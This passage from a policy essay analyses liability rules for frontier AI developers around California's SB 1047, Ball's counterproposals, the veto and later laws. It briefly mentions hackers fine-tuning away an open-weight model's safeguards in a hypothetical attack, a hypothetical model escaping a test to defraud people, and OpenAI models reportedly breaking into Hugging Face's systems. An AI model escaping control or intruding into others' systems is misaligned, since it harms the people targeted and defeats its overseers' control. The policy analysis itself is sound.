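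The bill would also have settled whether developers had a duty to guard against misuse by strangers. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought many courts would recognise such a duty but others might not, just as states differ over the liability of gun manufacturers. The bill gave victims no new right to sue, but it could also have helped them, because courts often treat a breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Mowshowitz was more careful than Wiener here, presenting the bill's main additions as transparency and the Attorney General's clear right to bring a case.

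Some of these additions would have fixed a weakness in ordinary negligence law. A company that investigates its model's dangers creates records that a victim's lawyers can later use against it, so it may prefer not to investigate. SB 1047 would have made developers test for those dangers and keep the results.

### Strict liability or negligence?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, criticised an earlier version of the bill in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (May 2024). He argued that developers should pay for the harm their frontier models cause even if they had been careful. Like Ball, he started from the fact that nobody knows how to make these systems reliably safe. But while Ball concluded that it was too early to impose a standard of care, Weil thought such a standard was not enough, because a victim can hardly prove that a developer should have used a better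 safety method if nobody has invented one.

Strict liability would give developers a reason to invent safety measures. Weil wanted them to ask what would make their models safe, rather than what would keep the Attorney General from proving a violation. He based his proposal on an existing rule for "abnormally dangerous activities" such as blasting and crop dusting. The rule applies to uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

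Weil saw that some disasters would cost more than a developer could pay or any insurer would cover. A company that would go bankrupt either way has no financial reason to keep a disaster from getting worse. He therefore wanted compulsory insurance, and large punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. He also criticised the bill for tying its penalties to the cost of training a model, since a cheaper model may be more dangerous.

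Courts would probably have been reluctant to adopt strict liability on their own. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and usually don't apply strict liability to a dangerous object once it has left the defendant's control. The second limit could exclude many harms caused by open-weight models.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and one of van der Merwe's co-authors, has since defended negligence at length in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He writes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers now. He values its breadth because it can cover models that are stolen, used only internally or given away, while product liability law may not cover any of these.

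Ramakrishnan's main concern about strict liability is that developers do not receive all the benefits of their models. Suppose a model would bring society $1 billion in benefits, including $200 million in profit for its developer, and cause $300 million in expected harm that no sensible precaution could prevent. Society would gain $700 million overall, but under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $100 million and would not release the model. Under negligence, the developer could release it without paying for that harm.

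This is a good answer to Weil's claim that strict liability would leave worthwhile models profitable. But if the expected harm were $2 billion, strict liability would stop the release without a court having to decide that the release itself was careless.

Ramakrishnan thinks current negligence law is inadequate. It usually gives no remedy for purely financial losses, so a customer might recover nothing if a badly designed AI sales agent defrauded her. He would extend developers' duties to cover cases like this, where a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. He would also let a jury find a developer negligent without further proof of carelessness when its model has plainly malfunctioned. This would bring negligence somewhat closer to the strict liability that Ball feared.

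The courts have begun to hear such cases without SB 1047. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle that case and four others. These cases are evidence against the idea that courts would treat AI like earlier software. But most tort claims settle, and a settlement does not establish what reasonable care requires of other developers. Even a broader law of negligence would not satisfy Ramakrishnan, who argues that regulation before harm occurs is "urgently required", partly because the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating risks.

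### An attack on 12 water systems

To see how these arguments would work in court, suppose SB 1047 is in force in 2026 and a developer releases an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, using $200 million of computing power. Hackers spend $50,000 on fine-tuning to remove its safeguards, then use it to attack the control systems of 12 water utilities. Each attack does $50 million of damage ($15 million in ruined equipment and $35 million in lost business and emergency supplies), for a total of $600 million.

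The Attorney General could easily show that the bill covered the original model. It would be harder to show that it covered the hackers' version, because the bill's oddly drafted clause on fine-tuning seems to leave out copies that cost so little to modify. The state could reply that the hackers had combined the model with other software, which another clause covered, or that the original model had materially enabled the attack.

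Next, the state would have to prove a lack of reasonable care. Suppose the developer skipped a tamper-resistant safeguard that would have cost $5 million, including the lost performance. If the safeguard would have cut the probability of a $600 million attack by one percentage point, it was worth $6 million and skipping it was careless; at half a point, it was worth only $3 million and skipping it was reasonable. Nobody can measure the probability that finely, so the court would look at the developer's protocol and at what its rivals did. A jury that had heard about 12 towns without water might not give the developer the benefit of the doubt. Ball's complaint about missing standards and his fear of hindsight both apply.

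The state would also have to connect the model to the damage. The hackers ran it on their own computers, so the developer has no record of their prompts, and investigators might recover only some of them. The state's expert says the hackers could have broken into two utilities without the model but needed it for the other ten, so it added $500 million of damage. The developer's expert says they could have broken into ten without it, so it added only $100 million. The bill does not specify whether the $500 million threshold counts all the damage from an attack or only the part that the model made possible. It also does not define "damage", and the ruined equipment accounts for only $180 million.

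Even below the threshold, the state could seek a penalty by showing that the developer had carelessly run an unreasonable risk of critical harm and that this had led to property damage. The penalty for a first violation could be up to $20 million, a tenth of the computing cost. The state could also seek damages, though the bill did not specify whose losses they would cover. Punitive damages would require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so carelessness alone would not be enough.

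A water utility suing for negligence could ignore the bill's $500 million threshold and its rules on which models were covered. It would have to persuade the court that the developer owed it a duty and that such misuse was foreseeable. Public warnings from AI experts and any mention of cyberattacks in the developer's own protocol would help. The utility would then face the same arguments about the safeguard and what the hackers could have done without the model. If it won, it could recover the cost of its ruined equipment. A nearby restaurant that lost a week's trade would probably get nothing, because negligence law rarely compensates people for purely financial losses.

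Under Weil's strict liability proposal, the utility would not have to prove that the developer should have installed the safeguard, but it would still have to prove that the model made a difference to the attack. The proposal would therefore not solve the problem of missing evidence that Ball raised.

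## Ball's alternatives, the veto and the laws that followed

Ball's main alternative in the summer of 2024 was federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) argued that Congress should preempt state laws on how companies develop AI models, but still let states regulate how people use AI, for example in hiring.

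### The case for federal preemption

Ball and Rozenshtein doubted that California, with a $60 billion budget deficit, could hire the experts it would need. Its legislators also had no access to classified intelligence about the risks. Their most basic objection was that it was undemocratic for California's legislature to decide how much risk the whole country should accept. It could do so because most of the leading AI companies were in the state, but most Americans had no vote there. They conceded that SB 1047 was "a good bet" for anyone who thought a catastrophe was likely soon and worth the cost of preventing, but they wanted the country as a whole to make that judgement.

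They suggested three ways to write the federal law:

- Congress could bar state rules that would hinder the distribution of open-weight models, and stop states from applying the same rules to closed models.
- It could reserve technical standards for federal agencies such as NIST, leaving states free to set standards only for software they bought themselves.
- It could limit state liability rules to a "rebuttable presumption" that users are responsible for what they do with a model. A court would start by blaming the user, and the injured person would have to show that the developer was at fault.

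Ball and Rozenshtein rejected the kind of immunity that Section 230, a federal statute, gives websites for what their users post. When a car hits a pedestrian, they argued, investigators can usually tell whether the driver was looking at a phone or the brakes failed, but nobody could yet make that kind of distinction for AI.

The plan's weakness was that it would have removed state rules before Congress had agreed on any of its own. After the veto, Frazier told Rozenshtein and colleagues that people who had said Congress should handle the issue should now get it to pass a law.

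### Newsom's veto message

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. He also said the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He did not mention negligence, reasonable care or open-weight models, the subjects of Ball's main objections.

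Newsom had a point about size, because the $100 million threshold would have left out a cheap but dangerous model. Ball also thought size was a poor guide. Two weeks before the veto, OpenAI had released its o1 models, which improved their answers by spending longer on each question. Ball said they were the most capable models on the market by standard tests, yet apparently fell below the bill's threshold. But while Newsom worried that the bill left small models out, Ball had worried since February that it would eventually cover start-ups. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, July 2025) proposed regulating large AI developers rather than particular models or uses.

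Newsom was less convincing when he said the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The bill addressed a model's capacity to cause a catastrophe and added no duties for routine uses such as summarising an email.

Newsom and Ball both wanted better evidence before the state imposed duties like these. But Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. Ball preferred federal law and wanted to change existing rules only after demonstrated harm.

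Ball welcomed Newsom's veto but disagreed with his reasoning. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he called Newsom wise to reject such a sweeping bill, but warned that the governor wanted more regulation, perhaps with separate rules for each use of AI. California already required would-be government contractors to report their uses of generative AI, which Ball compared to filing paperwork every time someone used a computer for something new.

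On the Lawfare podcast, he called the message "very confusing" and full of contradictions. Rozenshtein agreed, since Newsom had praised innovation and then given a reason to regulate even more models. Wiener made almost the same complaint in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office. He said that Newsom had faulted the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and had not offered this advice while there was time to amend it. In *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, Aguirre (2024) blamed lobbying by companies that wanted to be "accountable to no one."

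### Transparency and existing law

Ball suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. He developed the idea in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), which he wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who disagreed with him about SB 1047. They proposed four measures, which could be laws or voluntary commitments:

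- A developer would tell the public when it first saw a major new capability in a model, even before release. The federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
- It would publish the goals and principles it was training its models to follow.
- It would publish its safety case, meaning its argument that a model would behave as intended or at least not cause a catastrophe, with sensitive details removed.
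- Its employees would have whistleblower protections based on the final text of SB 1047.

Outside scientists could criticise a safety case, but no regulator would have to approve it. SB 1047 also required developers to publish a plan, but let the state seek penalties when careless safeguards led to harm.

For everything else, Ball wanted to rely on what he called conduct-based regulation. Existing law would apply to AI as usual, and legislators would change it only when they found a gap in practice. His example on the podcast was malicious deepfakes. Some states already protect a person's name and likeness, and a narrow statute could help in states that don't. Rozenshtein thought some rules for particular uses were unavoidable, such as a lawyer's duty to check that a case cited by an AI model is real.

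This approach works for deepfakes because legislators can learn from early cases, but it is poorly suited to the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because the first one could kill thousands of people. Ball's partial answer was transparency, which might reveal a dangerous capability before anyone used it.

### Ball's 2025 essays on liability

In February 2025, Ball published two articles to clear up confusion about liability, including his own. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* presents the history of American product liability as a warning. In the mid-20th century, judges and scholars such as Roger Traynor and Guido Calabresi extended strict liability to manufactured goods, hoping for a "race to the top" on safety. Ball heard the same arguments in the AI debate. He blamed the change for a surge in lawsuits and an insurance crisis. Malpractice premiums rose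 by 30 per cent a year, vaccine makers left the market, and some towns could not get insurance. A few victims won large awards, but most got nothing.

This history is a better argument against Weil's strict liability proposal than against SB 1047, which, as Ball acknowledged, relied on negligence. He called the reforms a failure but said nobody could know how many lives they had saved. He later corrected the article to say that, since the late 1990s, influential guidance for judges had treated design defects more like negligence.

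His opening example was also weaker than he made it sound. A jury awarded $289 million to a groundskeeper who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer, and later rulings cut the award to $21 million. Ball presented this as a jury overruling the experts, and listed the World Health Organization among those who considered the chemical an unlikely carcinogen. But the WHO's cancer agency had classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015.

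In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball wrote that "in all likelihood, tort liability already applies to AI systems". Software companies had long escaped most claims, but no statute protected software in general, and courts had begun to accept some cases, including one against Snap over a filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling. Ball therefore thought that defending the status quo was the riskiest course for AI developers. He offered three alternatives:

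- A regulator would set standards. It could be a public agency like the Food and Drug Administration or a private body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. In return, developers would get a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability, or firm limits on what they could owe.
- Companies or a standards body would write best practices. A developer that met them would have a safe harbour, while one that ignored them could still sell its products and risk being sued.
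- AI systems acting for the developer and the customer would negotiate a contract dividing the risk. A florist might get more generous terms than a hospital. The developer would get a shield from tort claims.

Ball was most excited about the contracts, but said they probably would not cover catastrophes. He thought liability in general did little to prevent catastrophes, because the possible losses are so extreme that managers tend to avoid thinking about them. He suggested adding collective insurance, as the nuclear industry has, or standards aimed at catastrophic risk.

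### Injured strangers and safe harbours

In the comments on Hyperdimensional, a reader named Cullen, apparently the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, objected that contracts did not address the main question SB 1047 had raised. If hackers use a model to shut down a hospital, an injured patient has no contract with the developer. Someone has to bear the loss, and Cullen thought it should be a careless developer rather than a blameless patient, partly because only the developer could have made the model safer. Ball had complained about the cost of lawsuits, but Cullen pointed out that the cost usually hurts victims more than companies.

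Ball replied that safety advocates were too preoccupied with injured bystanders, and that contracts could help with some of those cases. He accepted that contracts could not deal with catastrophes, and said this was one reason he had also outlined a proposal "not that different from sb 1047".

Cullen took this to mean the option based on industry standards. That option resembles SB 1047 in that both would compare a developer's precautions with good practice in the industry. But SB 1047 treated a developer's safety plan as "relevant but not conclusive", whereas Ball's safe harbour would end the case. Courts already accept compliance with industry standards as evidence of care, but juries can find it insufficient. Cullen saw no reason to take that freedom away before the standards were known, and he expected standards written by the companies themselves to drift towards "a rubber stamp". He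 was more comfortable with a system under public oversight.

Ball remained doubtful about negligence. He cited research suggesting that the threat of lawsuits does little to make companies more careful, and predicted that lawyers would stretch the term "critical harms" to cover ordinary accidents. Cullen shared some of his doubt about catastrophes, but still thought liability was one of the better tools available.

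Another reader, apparently Weil, was willing to let contract law handle harms to users. But he said contracts could not help when a model hurt a third party in a way its user could not have foreseen, or when a user who misused the model could not pay for the harm. Ball's reply to Cullen does not resolve either case.

### Private regulators

Two months later, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a safe harbour that addressed part of Cullen's criticism. A government commission would license several private regulators, each independent of the industry and with its own standards. A developer that chose one and submitted to yearly audits would be protected from all tort claims over other people's misuse of its models. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. If a regulator ignored violations,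 the commission could revoke its licence. Every developer it had certified would then lose protection, which would give developers a reason to avoid lax regulators.

Ball argued that AI was becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company, and he thought that holding AI developers liable for all misuse would be like holding them liable for the misuse of intelligence itself. He noted that many of the industries protected from such lawsuits are heavily regulated. Under his plan, a developer could refuse regulation but would then have no safe harbour.

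Under this plan, if someone misused a certified developer's model to harm a stranger, the victim could not recover damages from the developer for ordinary carelessness. Ball pointed out that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85 per cent under the federal vaccine compensation programme. But his outline includes no similar fund for people harmed by AI.

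The safe harbour would not cover a developer's own accidents. Ball wrote that if an OpenAI model escaped from a test and began defrauding people, the company "could and likely should face tort liability". On that reasoning, the safe harbour would not have protected OpenAI, where Ball now works, when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026.

### SB 53 and the other state laws

Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The new law kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents, but dropped the duty of reasonable care.

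| | SB 1047 (final text) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Release of a model posing an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

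California can penalise a large developer for failing to publish a plan, breaking it or misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but not for having a weak plan. Anthropic had wanted similar limits on enforcement before any harm occurred. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) illustrates the drawback with xAI, whose plan describes its precautions only in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to make the company say more.

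SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so Newsom accepted a size threshold after all. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which brings the law closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of regulating large companies.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. Illinois also requires independent audits, but Bullock fears that auditors will compete to be lenient because developers pay them.

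### Developer liability in late 2026

None of these laws replaces ordinary negligence law, which remains the main way for someone injured by a developer's carelessness to seek compensation. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model state bill drafted for the Future of Life Institute, would go further by treating frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would also let victims recover their full losses from any one of several responsible companies.

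In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in 2026. It would require safety plans and audits and, for three years, block state laws "specifically regulating" AI development. The ban would almost certainly cover a new SB 1047, but ordinary negligence suits would probably survive because the draft exempts generally applicable laws. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but opposes it as written, because it would also block state laws passed later, when the risks may be greater.

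The disagreement over preemption has continued. Londono (2026) argued in October, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, that Senator Maria Cantwell's separate framework would help only if it overrode state laws. The law professor Zephyr Teachout disagreed in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), criticising AI companies for seeking preemption and a special regulator even as they warned that their products could cause mass destruction. In late November, Rubenstein (2026) wrote in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states had a moral duty to protect their citizens unless Congress acted.

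The courts have not settled the question either. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) recounts a Florida case in which Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense bond with a chatbot. Because that case concerned harm to the chatbot's own user, it gives little guidance on SB 1047's main concern, criminals using a model to hurt other people.

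Ball came to trust the courts more than he had in 2024, when he wanted Congress to stop states from creating most forms of developer liability. After SB 53 became law, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that he had had a "change of heart" about the common law. He argued that no new liability law was needed because the common law already held AI developers accountable. He said it would probably serve well for the next few years, though it might eventually need profound changes. He drafted a federal bill that would leave the common law in place, require transparency from large developers, and, for three years, block state laws on AI pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health.
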